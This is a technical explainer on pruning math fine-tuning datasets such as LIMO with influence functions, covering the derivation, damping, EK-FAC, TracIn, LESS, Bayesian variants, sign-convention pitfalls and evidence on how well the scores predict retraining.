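# Pruning Math Fine-Tuning Data with Influence Functions: How It Works and Where It Fails

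## Fine-tuning on worked solutions and the aim of pruning

An influence function is a formula that estimates, without retraining, how a trained model would behave if one of its training examples had counted for a little more or a little less. Researchers who work on large language models use these estimates to trace an answer back to the training data. They also use them to prune the data, which means removing the examples with the worst scores, and then train again on the rest. Math suits pruning well because final answers are easy to check and some useful training sets are small enough to score one example at a time. In *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on LIMO, a set of about 800 worked solutions to hard math problems.

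### How a model learns from worked solutions

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It gets most of its knowledge from pretraining on a vast body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a much shorter round of training that follows, on examples of the behavior the developers want. In mathematics, an example consists of a question, a step-by-step solution (the reasoning trace, or chain of thought) and a final answer. Traces can be long, averaging about 3,600 tokens in the pool of 59,029 questions assembled for *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). People rarely write these traces, and a Google model, Gemini Flash Thinking, produced the ones in *s1*.

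During training the model receives the question and the solution up to some point, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The optimizer then adjusts the parameters θ so that the token in the written solution becomes more probable. For an example *d* with question *q* and solution tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, the quantity it pushes down is the loss

$$L(d,\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid q, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}).$$

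The sum includes the trace and the answer but not the question, which the model is given as input. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 such examples, going through the set five times in 315 small steps. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

This loss does not measure whether the mathematics is correct. Learning to reproduce a wrong step lowers it just as learning to reproduce a right one does. Yet wrong solutions do not necessarily ruin a training set. An automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of the solutions in the final *s1* set, and the team deliberately kept the others because it wanted the model to learn a way of reasoning. Checking whether a solution is correct is therefore not enough to tell whether it is a good training example.

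### Why 800 examples can rival 100,000

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with 2,125 difficult problems. Three reasoning models wrote candidate solutions: DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model distilled from it, and QwQ-32B. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the team kept the highest-scoring solution to each problem, ranked the resulting problem-solution pairs and took the top 800. The scores come from fixed rules, and solution length makes up 30% of each score. The code repository, GAIR's *LIMO* (2025), lists an original set of 817 examples and a revised set of 800 from July 30, 2025. Humane and colleagues do not specify which set they pruned.

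Training on those 800 examples raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, from 16.5% to 63.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam. Its average over all the benchmarks in the paper rose from 49.9% to 78.1%. Training instead on a set of 114,000 examples raised the average to only 58.3%, and training on another set of 100,000 lowered it to 32.3%.

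The usual explanation is that pretraining has already covered the mathematics, and a few good solutions are enough to get the model to use it. The idea is older than reasoning models. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes LIMA, an earlier project that fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts and responses. Ye and colleagues tested the explanation by fine-tuning Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has the same architecture but weaker pretraining, on the same LIMO examples. It scored 9.2% on the AIME, and a 3-billion-parameter model from the newer family scored 2.5%, which indicates that small sets work for models that already have most of the ability they need.

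The evidence that LIMO's lead comes from *leaving examples out* is weaker than the headline result suggests. The sets of 100,000 and more contain other problems with solutions from other sources, so they differ in more than size. Within LIMO's own pool, the AIME score rose with more data, from 57.5% with the top 400 examples to 63.3% with the top 800 and 69.6% with the top 2,000, so the lower-ranked examples were apparently still worth including. Muennighoff and colleagues made the same kind of comparison and found roughly a tie. Their chosen 1,000 examples gave 50.0% on the AIME and 93.0% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, while the full pool of 59,029 gave 53.3% and 92.8%. Training on the small set took far less computing (7 processor-hours against 394), but these results don't show that the other 58,000 examples were harmful.

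Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, worked out when training on a subset should beat training on the full dataset. They analyzed a simple linear classifier that learns from labels of varying quality, while an imperfect judge decides which examples to keep. In three of the four regimes they simulated, keeping everything gave the lowest error. Keeping a small set of hard examples did better only where data was abundant and the source of the labels was strong. They see the same split in published AIME scores, where a thousand examples suffice for the average question, but accuracy on the hardest questions climbs from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. One of their comparisons, 56.7% for the 1,000 *s1* examples against 53.3% for the full pool, is shaky because the higher figure comes from a run that forced the model to think for longer.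 Without the extra thinking, the small set scored 50.0%.

### The question that pruning asks

Write *A(D)* for the accuracy of a model after fine-tuning on the set *D*, and let *S* be some of the examples in *D*. Pruning asks for

$$\Delta(S) = A(D \setminus S) - A(D),$$

the change in accuracy if the examples in *S* had been absent and everything else had stayed the same. If Δ is positive, the model is better off without them. This is a question about cause and effect in training, and the look of a solution may be a poor guide to it.

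The direct way to answer it is to retrain the model without the examples in question. For a single example this is leave-one-out retraining, which Rohit and Laird (2024), in *Importance of training data points*, describe as the standard measure of an example's importance. Doing this for every example takes a prohibitive amount of computation. At 7 processor-hours per run, testing each of the 1,000 *s1* examples would take about 7,000 processor-hours. For the full pool, 59,029 runs of 394 processor-hours each come to some 23 million, or more than 2,600 years on one processor. Those runs would still only test examples one at a time. There are more than 10¹¹¹ ways to choose which 80 of 800 examples to drop, and Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, call the direct search for the best subset impractical. Each test would also need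 repeating, because removing one example in 800 usually changes accuracy by less than the difference between two runs on identical data. Influence functions replace all these runs with a calculation on one fine-tuned model.

### Pruning and selection

In Humane and colleagues' work, pruning removes 10, 20 or 50% of a dataset. Selection keeps a small part of a large pool, often 5 to 10% and sometimes much less, as when Muennighoff and colleagues kept 1.7%. Both can use the same scores, but a result for one may not hold for the other.

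If a pruning rule keeps 720 of 800 examples and a random draw also keeps 720, the two sets share 648 examples on average. Any difference after training has to come from the other 72 in each set, so even a very good rule will probably gain little. If each keeps only 40, they share about two. The rule then has much more room to beat chance, and more room to go wrong, for instance by choosing 40 near-copies of the same solution. Removing a few examples and keeping a few also depend on different ends of the ranking, so a score that reliably finds the few harmful examples may be useless for ordering the good ones.

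Nayak and colleagues studied selection by drawing between 500 and 10,000 examples from a general pool of instructions to train Meta's Llama-2-7B for particular tasks. Selection methods did best with small subsets. As the subsets grew, randomly chosen ones often performed as well as or better than those chosen by popular methods. This is a reason for caution about mild pruning, which keeps nearly all the data, but it does not establish how pruning affects a curated set of math solutions. LIMO is also an awkward test case because it is already the product of selection. Humane and colleagues concede that their results may understate what influence scores could do on a larger and less filtered set.

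### The cheaper rules

Influence scores are expensive, so they have to beat rules that cost little or nothing.

A test of pruning needs at least a random baseline, in which the same number of examples is dropped by chance. Without it, one could mistake the effect of a smaller set for the effect of choosing the right examples to remove. This is a real risk because, in the main test by Humane and colleagues, the model trained after randomly removing 10% of the examples scored higher than the one trained on the full set on all five reported benchmarks.

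Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and computing it takes one pass of the model over each example. The pruning experiment uses a variant, Mid-PPL, that keeps examples from the middle of the range, on the theory that those with the lowest perplexity are trivial and those with the highest are outliers.

Keeping the longest traces takes even less compute, and it favors hard problems because they tend to need more steps. In *s1*, training on the 1,000 longest traces gave slightly better results than the team's own selection on a science test (59.6% against 57.6%) but worse results on MATH500 (90.4% against 93.0%). Humane and colleagues did not include a length rule among their baselines, which is a real gap because LIMO and *s1* both rely heavily on length.

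RDS+ selects training examples that resemble the target questions. It runs each text through the model and takes a position-weighted average of the hidden states, the vectors the model computes internally for each token. It then compares the averages of training and target examples. It cycles through the targets, adding the most similar remaining training example for each, until the subset is full. RDS+ needs no gradients, so it takes less compute than LESS, which selects examples by comparing their gradients.

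### The benchmarks and pass@1

Six sets of questions recur in this work.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 1,319 |
| MATH500 | Competition problems of varying difficulty | 500 |
| AMC23 | Problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions | 40 |
| AIME24 | The 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999 | 30 |
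| OlympiadBench | Olympiad-level problems | 675 |
| GPQA (Diamond) | PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics | 198 |

Humane and colleagues do not state how many questions each benchmark contains, so the counts given for AMC23, OlympiadBench and GPQA are the ones that fit the fractions in the reported scores. GPQA tests whether training on mathematics harms other abilities. MATH500 is not an independent check on the result, because the pruning experiment uses it both as the source of target answers and to choose which saved version of each model to test.

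The measure throughout is pass@1, the chance that a single answer from the model is correct. A model that samples its tokens can answer the same question differently each time, so Humane and colleagues drew eight answers per question. If *c* of the eight are right, the question counts for *c*/8, and pass@1 is the average over all questions. (They list a sampling setting, top-k = 1, that would make all eight answers the same. Their AMC23 scores include fractions of a question, so this is probably a misprint.)

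Generating eight answers per question reduces the effect of luck on each question's score, but it doesn't increase the number of questions. Each AIME question is worth 3.3 percentage points. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared training on their 1,000 examples with training on the full pool, the 95% interval for the difference in AIME scores ran from −13 to +20 points.

### The procedure in five steps

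1. Fine-tune. Train the starting model on the whole set. Humane and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and went through LIMO ten times.
2. Choose target answers. Give held-out questions to the model before and after fine-tuning. The questions that went from wrong to right form the correct set *C*, and those that went from right to wrong form the incorrect set *I*.
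3. Score. For each pair of a training example and a target answer, compute an influence score, which estimates whether extra weight on the example would make that answer more or less likely.
4. Combine and cut. Average each example's scores over *C* and over *I*, merge the two averages into one ranking and remove the bottom of it. For the 50% cut, Humane and colleagues merged them with a sign-and-square rule. For the lighter cuts they applied thresholds to the scores and ranks.
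5. Retrain. Go back to the starting model, fine-tune it on the examples that remain, and compare its pass@1 with that of models trained on the full set and on equally large subsets from the cheaper rules.

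## Estimating how one training example affects one answer

The scores in step 3 come from a calculation that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s to find which data points most affect a fitted model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Humane and colleagues adopted that paper's derivation and approximations.

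### From extra weight to a score

Suppose that fine-tuning has found the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss over *n* training examples,

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(d_i,\theta).$$

Now give one example *d* some extra weight ε. The best parameters become

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \,\big[J(\theta) + \varepsilon L(d,\theta)\big].$$

Setting ε = 1/*n* adds a second copy of *d*, and setting ε = −1/*n* removes *d* by canceling its loss. The aim is to find how θ(ε) changes without repeating the minimization.

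At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small ε

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \nabla L(d,\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiate this equation with respect to ε. Both terms change because θ(ε) moves, and the second also changes because ε multiplies it:

$$\big[\nabla^2 J + \varepsilon \nabla^2 L(d)\big]\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(d,\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

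At ε = 0 the second term in the brackets vanishes. Write *H* for the Hessian, the matrix ∇²*J*(θ*) of second derivatives of the training loss. Solving for the shift in the parameters gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(d,\theta^*).$$

This vector has one entry per parameter, or 8 billion entries for Llama-3-8B, so it is of little use by itself. What matters is some quantity *f*(θ) that depends on the parameters, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The chain rule turns the shift in the parameters into a change in *f*:

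$$\mathcal{I}_f(d) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(d,\theta^*).$$

This number is the influence score of *d* on *f*. Multiplying it by −1/*n* gives the predicted change in *f* if *d* were removed from the training set.

Two of the formula's three factors are gradients. The gradient ∇*L*(*d*, θ*) gives the direction in which the loss on *d* rises fastest, so training on *d* moves the parameters the opposite way. This gradient is large when the model predicts *d* badly and almost zero when the model already reproduces *d*. Even a flawless solution therefore gets a score near zero if the model already predicts it well, while an outlier can get a very large score. The gradient ∇*f* measures how sensitive the target quantity is to each parameter.

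The inverse Hessian between them accounts for the rest of the training set. *d* can move the parameters far in directions where the training loss is nearly flat, but only slightly where the loss curves steeply, because moving them there would worsen the fit to other examples.

Including the Hessian can reverse the ranking of two training examples. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, and the target's gradient is (1, 1). Example A has the gradient (3, 0) and example B has (0, 1). Without the Hessian, and ignoring the minus sign, the dot product with the target's gradient is 3 for A and 1 for B. Including the Hessian divides each component by its curvature, which changes the scores to 0.3 for A and 10 for B.

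In Koh and Liang's experiment with a simple classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, leaving out the Hessian made every training image with the same label as the test image look helpful and every image with the other label look harmful. The full formula identified many harmful images that shared the test image's label.

### A case with one parameter

For example, suppose a model consists of a single number θ and is trained on three points, 0, 2 and 4. The loss on a point *z* is ½(θ − *z*)². The average loss is lowest at the mean of the points, so θ* = 2, and its second derivative is 1, so *H* = 1. The target is 3, and its loss is *f*(θ) = ½(θ − 3)². At θ = 2, this loss is 0.5 and its gradient is −1.

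The gradient of the loss on the training point 4 is 2 − 4 = −2, so the point's influence score is −(−1)(1)(−2) = −2. Multiplying the score by −⅓ gives a predicted increase of 0.67 in the target's loss when the point is removed. Refitting without the point gives the mean of 0 and 2, which is 1. The target's loss there is 2, so the actual increase is 1.5. The same steps give the table's values for the other two points.

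| Point removed | Predicted shift in θ | Actual shift in θ | Predicted change in target loss | Actual change in target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.67 | −1 | +0.67 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | +0.67 | +1 | −0.67 | −0.5 |

The predictions have the right signs but the wrong sizes, for two reasons. First, the formula extrapolates from an infinitesimal change in weight. Removing a point also leaves fewer points to determine θ, and in this example the actual shift is *n*/(*n* − 1) times the predicted one, or 1.5 times for three points but only 1.001 times for 800. Second, the formula treats the target's loss as linear in θ, but the loss curve gets steeper as θ moves away from 3 and flatter as θ approaches it. For the removal of 0, the formula predicts that a loss of 0.5 will fall by 0.67, which is impossible because the loss cannot be negative.

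Both errors would be small for one example among 800 if a language model's loss were as well behaved as this one. The estimates here are good enough for a pruning rule that uses only the order of the examples. But the formula gives 0 and 4 scores of equal size, even though removing one hurts three times as much as removing the other helps. This kind of error is more likely to affect rules that weigh the size of helpful influence against that of harmful influence, such as the sign-and-square rule.

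### Which sign means help

In the example, *f* is the target's loss. The point 4 has a negative score because extra weight on it would lower that loss, so a negative score means a point helps and a positive score means it harms. If *f* is a log-likelihood, the signs mean the opposite. For a language model, the log-likelihood of an answer is minus its cross-entropy loss, so switching from one to the other reverses the sign of every score.

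Published formulas and code libraries use different sign conventions. Koh and Liang use a loss and rank helpful examples by the negative of the score. Grosse and colleagues use the log-probability of a completion given its prompt. The library pyDVL uses two losses but omits the minus sign, so positive scores again mark useful examples. *Influence Functions & Preconditioners*, a documentation page for the Bergson library, also omits the minus sign from the formula.

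| Source | Target quantity *f* | Minus sign in the formula | Meaning of a positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | Loss | Yes | Harm |
| Grosse and colleagues | Log-likelihood | Yes | Help |
| pyDVL | Loss | No | Help |
| Humane and colleagues, as printed | Loss | Yes | Harm, but they read it as help |

The last row is a real inconsistency. Humane and colleagues print a formula with both a minus sign and a cross-entropy loss on the target completion. By that formula, a high score on a correct answer means that extra weight on the training example makes the answer less likely. Yet they remove examples with low scores on correct answers, which they treat as contributing least, and examples with high scores on incorrect answers, which they treat as pushing the model toward mistakes. Code that followed the printed formula would instead remove the examples that most favor correct answers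 and those that most discourage incorrect ones. Under the rule for the 50% cut, it would reverse the whole ranking and keep the wrong half.

This is probably a misprint. The method comes from Grosse and colleagues, whose *f* is a log-likelihood. Replacing the log-likelihood with a loss while keeping the minus sign would produce this mismatch. The reported accuracies also fit the intended sign better, but there was only one training run per setting, which is too few to establish which sign the code used.

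An implementer can check the sign by scoring a training example against its own solution. Extra weight on the example should make that solution more likely, so the score should be negative if it measures the change in loss and positive if it measures the change in log-likelihood. In the one-parameter case, which uses a loss, scoring the point 4 against itself gives −(−2)(1)(−2) = −4, as expected.

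From here on, *f* is the log-likelihood of an answer, and a positive score means that the answer becomes more likely. High scores are therefore desirable on the correct set *C* and undesirable on the incorrect set *I*.

### Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix

The derivation assumes a single minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. Fine-tuned language models break this assumption. They have so many parameters that different settings can fit the data equally well. The loss then has no curvature in some directions, and *H* has no inverse. Training also usually stops before reaching a minimum, at a point where the loss can curve downward in some directions. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) lists early stopping as one reason the true Hessian often cannot be used in the formula.

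Near-zero curvature causes problems in practice as well as in theory. Rounding can turn a curvature of exactly zero into a tiny number, and dividing by that number produces a huge value that outweighs everything else. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) handles this with a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the directions without curvature.

The usual remedy has two parts. The first is to replace *H* with the Gauss-Newton matrix. A network turns parameters into outputs, and the loss turns outputs into a number. Differentiating twice gives one term for the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs and another for the curvature of the network itself. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first,

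$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{J}^\top H_{\hat y}\,\mathbf{J}\big],$$

where **J** holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters and *H*ŷ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. Only the discarded term can produce negative curvature, so *G* has none. It can still have zeros, and so the second part of the remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant λ to the curvature in every direction:

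$$\mathcal{I}_f(d) \approx -\nabla f^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(d).$$

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) still describes this substitution as standard practice.

Damping can change the ranking. In the two-parameter example, A scores 0.3 and B scores 10 without damping. With λ = 1, the scores are 0.27 and 0.91. With λ = 10, they are 0.15 and 0.10, so A ranks first again, as it did when the Hessian was left out. Heavy damping makes all directions count about equally, so the scores become nearly proportional to a plain product of gradients.

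Researchers have no agreed way to choose λ. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for a small image network, *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* treats λ as a setting to tune, and *Distributional Training Data Attribution* sets it equal to the weight decay, the penalty that training already places on large parameters. *Simple Influence*, a small code library by the developer pomonam, gives a version that derives λ from the training schedule as 1/(η*K*), where η is the average learning rate and *K* is the number of updates. This formula gives heavy damping for a short run with small steps, which makes sense because such a run cannot move the parameters far along flat directions. Humane and colleagues do not report their λ, so another team could follow their description and still get a different ranking.

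The repaired formula also measures something slightly different from the effect of retraining. Grosse and colleagues interpret it as the response of a modified objective,

$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta,\theta^s)+\varepsilon L(d,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

where θˢ is the trained model, converged or not, and *D*ᵢ measures how far the model's predictions on example *i* have moved from their current values. The estimate therefore describes a small adjustment to the finished model that leaves its other predictions almost unchanged. Pruning, in contrast, goes back to the starting model and trains again. If *d* mattered because it sent training down a different path early on, the score can miss it.

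Early evidence for this workaround was encouraging but came from a network with only 2,616 parameters. Koh and Liang applied damping to a digit classifier that had not converged, then retrained it repeatedly, leaving out one of the 100 most influential images each time. The predicted changes in loss correlated with the actual changes at 0.86. Results on language models are more mixed.

### EK-FAC and the restriction to MLP layers

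For a model with 8 billion parameters, *G* has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoided storing the matrix by approximating the product of its inverse and a vector in many small steps. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which replaces *G* with a structured matrix that is easy to invert.

The approximation begins by treating each layer of the network separately and ignoring the curvature between layers. Within a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the gradient for one token is the product of two vectors, the layer's input **a** and the gradient **s** at the layer's output. The curvature of that layer is the average of products of these vectors:

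$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{a}\mathbf{a}^\top \otimes \mathbf{s}\mathbf{s}^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{a}\mathbf{a}^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{s}\mathbf{s}^\top\big] = A\otimes S.$$

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. Replacing the average of the products with the product of the averages is exact only if the inputs and the output gradients vary independently, but it lets two small matrices, *A* and *S*, replace the much larger curvature matrix. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights and a curvature matrix with 256 trillion entries, while *A* and *S* have 32 million between them. This approximation is K-FAC, an older method that researchers developed to speed up training.

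The eigenvalue correction reduces K-FAC's approximation error. The eigenvectors of a curvature matrix are directions in parameter space, and the eigenvalues are the curvature along them. EK-FAC keeps the directions that come from *A* and *S* but re-estimates the curvature along each one as the average squared size of the gradient in that direction. To apply the inverse of the damped matrix to a gradient, EK-FAC rotates the gradient into these directions, divides each component by its curvature plus λ, and rotates the result back. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) found that more accurate Hessian approximations give better influence scores, and that K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues account for most of the error.

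To approximate *G* correctly, one has to sample each next token from the model's own predictions, rather than use the token in the written solution. The gradients for these sampled tokens are then used to compute *A*, *S* and the corrected eigenvalues. The gradient of a long solution is a sum over thousands of tokens, whose gradients may be correlated. Grosse and colleagues fit *A* and *S* as if the tokens were independent, then use the full sum to measure the eigenvalues. This accounts for correlations along each chosen direction but can miss those between directions.

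Each transformer block contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Grosse and colleagues compute influence only through the MLP weights and treat the rest as fixed. They point out that MLPs hold most of a transformer's parameters and that earlier work had located factual knowledge there, but they concede that the restriction probably misses some influence. Humane and colleagues use the same restriction, although their fine-tuning updated every parameter. EK-FAC ignores curvature between layers, so the score is a sum of one term per layer, and the restriction drops the attention terms. Dropping them could matter more for mathematics than for recalling facts, because each line of a solution depends on earlier ones and attention connects them.

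### TracIn and LESS

Another way to estimate influence is to track how much each training step on *d* changed the loss on a target *v*. This method, TracIn, does not require the model to be at a minimum of the loss, and it does not use a Hessian. Pruthi and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) restates the derivation.

Let ℓ be the loss and θₜ the parameters before step *t*. For a small step, the change in the target's loss is approximately the slope times the distance moved:

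$$\ell(v;\theta_{t+1})-\ell(v;\theta_t)\approx\big\langle\nabla\ell(v;\theta_t),\,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\big\rangle.$$

Plain gradient descent on *d* with learning rate ηₜ moves the parameters by −ηₜ∇ℓ(*d*; θₜ). Substituting this gives

$$\ell(v;\theta_{t+1})-\ell(v;\theta_t)\approx-\eta_t\big\langle\nabla\ell(v;\theta_t),\nabla\ell(d;\theta_t)\big\rangle.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step on *d* lowers the loss on *v*. Training uses *d* once per epoch (one pass through the data), so adding up the effects over *N* epochs and dropping the minus sign gives the TracIn score,

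$$\mathrm{TracIn}(d,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar\eta_i\big\langle\nabla\ell(v;\theta_i),\nabla\ell(d;\theta_i)\big\rangle,$$

where θᵢ is the model after epoch *i* and η̄ᵢ is the learning rate during that epoch. A positive score means help, because the dropped minus sign turns a fall in loss into a positive number.

For a single saved model, TracIn's score is the influence formula with the identity matrix in place of the inverse Hessian. In the two-parameter example, it ranks A above B. TracIn measures the immediate effect of each training step taken on *d*, but not whether steps on other examples move the parameters back, which the inverse Hessian is meant to account for. However, TracIn uses several models saved during training, while an influence function uses only the final one.

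LESS changes TracIn in two ways to suit language models. First, developers usually train them with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients and squared gradients. LESS therefore replaces the gradient of *d* with the update Γ(*d*, θ) that Adam would make. Second, it uses the cosine of the angle between the vectors instead of their dot product:

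$$\mathrm{LESS}(d,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar\eta_i\cos\big(\nabla\ell(v;\theta_i),\,\Gamma(d,\theta_i)\big).$$

Xia and colleagues use the cosine to correct for answer length. They average the loss over the tokens of an answer, and the gradient of this average tends to be smaller for long answers. With a dot product, the method strongly favored short examples, and the resulting models did markedly worse. The cosine removes this bias by ignoring the size of the vectors, but this also discards useful information, because the size of a gradient partly reflects how much the model still has to learn from an example.

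Adam's running averages depend on which examples the model has trained on, but selecting those examples requires the averages. Xia and colleagues therefore get the averages from a warm-up run of four epochs on a random 5% of the data. To keep the gradient vectors manageable, they train only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), which for Llama-2-7B is less than 2% of the model's size. They then compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves dot products.

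When the target task has several subtasks, LESS ranks each training example by its highest score on any subtask and keeps the top 5%. This suits selection, which aims to find useful examples for every subtask, better than pruning, because an example that helps with one kind of problem and harms several others still gets a high score.

### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, a paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, avoid inverting the Hessian in a different way. They replace the single trained model with a probability distribution over parameter settings *w*, in which settings with a low training loss are more likely:

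$$p(w)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_{i}\beta_i\,\ell_i(w)\Big).$$

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training example *i* and βᵢ is its weight, normally 1. Raising the weight of one example shifts probability toward the settings that fit it well. If those settings also tend to have a low loss φ on the target, the average of φ falls. Differentiating that average with respect to βᵢ makes this exact:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(w)]}{\partial\beta_i}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\phi(w)\big).$$

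The influence of a training example on a target is therefore the negative of the covariance between their losses as the parameters vary. When φ is a loss, a negative influence means that training on the example helps by lowering the target's loss.

In the one-parameter case, the distribution is a bell curve centered on 2 with variance ⅓. The covariance predicts that removing the point 4 raises the target's loss by 0.72 and that removing 0 lowers it by 0.61. The actual changes are 1.5 and 0.5, so both predictions are somewhat closer than the classical formula's 0.67. The covariance is more accurate because it accounts for the curvature of the losses as well as their slopes. When the Hessian has an inverse, the classical influence function is the leading term of the Bayesian one.

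Nobody can compute the covariance exactly for a neural network, so Kreer and colleagues estimate it by sampling. The sampling starts from the trained model, and each step moves the parameters down the gradient of the training loss, pulls them back toward the trained values and adds random noise. During sampling, the program records the loss on every training example and every target. The covariance between an example's losses and a target's losses gives the influence score. The method works for any differentiable network and can include the attention weights that MLP-only scores leave out.

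The Bayesian method still requires arbitrary choices. The strength of the pull toward the trained model acts much like λ, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a rigorous way to set it. The sampler may also explore the region around the trained model poorly. On small image classifiers, the Bayesian scores predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC did. On a fine-tuned language model, they did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling. The evidence for fine-tuning data favors EK-FAC, but it comes from a model with 14 million parameters, more than 500 times smaller than the one Humane and colleagues used to score LIMO.

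## How well the estimates predict retraining

A score is useful for pruning only if it predicts what happens when the model is retrained without the example. Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix make the formula usable on a model that has not reached a minimum or whose Hessian has no inverse, but they do not guarantee accurate predictions. The derivation also assumes a small change in the weight given to training examples, such as removing one example out of 800, but pruning removes 80 or more at once.

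The assumption of a single minimum also matters, because it implies that training ends with the same weights wherever it starts. A neural network has many minima, and the one it reaches depends on its starting weights and the order of the data.

### The question the formula answers

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much each broken assumption matters. They began with true retraining, which leaves out one example and starts from the original weights. They then turned it into the influence estimate through five changes:

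1. Start from the trained model instead of the original weights.
2. Add the penalty on moving the parameters that damping implies.
3. Replace the training loss with a penalty on changing the model's current predictions, so that a half-trained model counts as optimal.
4. Replace the curved response to the example's weight with a straight line.
5. Solve the resulting equations approximately.

After each change, they measured how far the network's outputs had moved. The first three changes accounted for most of the gap in every task, from regression to language modeling. For most networks, the effects of the last two were at least ten times smaller. In a small transformer trained on text, the third change had the largest effect.

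The first three changes lead to a modified objective that keeps the model close to its trained state. Bae and colleagues call its solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), and Grosse and colleagues later used the same objective for large language models. *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats the damped formula as exact for the PBRF, not as an approximation to retraining.

To find out which quantity the estimates predict, Bae and colleagues trained five networks to recognize handwritten digits and deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated changes in test loss and the changes they obtained in three other ways.

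| Network | Retraining from the original weights | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The first column makes a strong relationship unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a weak one, because correlations of about ±0.2 arise by chance with only 20 deletions.

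Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the result of retraining, and that these estimates are still useful for tasks such as finding mislabeled examples. They consider part of the gap an advantage of the formula. If training stopped early, continuing it without one example mostly shows the effect of training for longer rather than the effect of removing the example. This point doesn't help pruning much, because pruning restarts training from the initial model, as in the first column. The estimates may still predict retraining better for fine-tuning than they did in these experiments. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model instead of random weights, so different runs probably end up closer together. Bae and colleagues did not test this.

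### Different runs, different rankings

Two runs on identical data produce different models and therefore different influence scores. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two images from the same class. One of the images got a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. Both scores could be right for their own run, but a score that is right for only one run is a poor guide to pruning, because the model is retrained in a new run after the data is pruned.

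Panda and colleagues measured this problem on a larger scale by repeating training with different random seeds and comparing the sets of examples that each run selected. Their consistency score is the average Jaccard similarity, which is the number of examples two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. If two runs each mark 80 of 800 examples for removal and agree on 40, the similarity is 40/120, or 0.33. By chance, they would agree on about 8, for a similarity of about 0.05. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK (a method that compares compressed gradients) all had low consistency.

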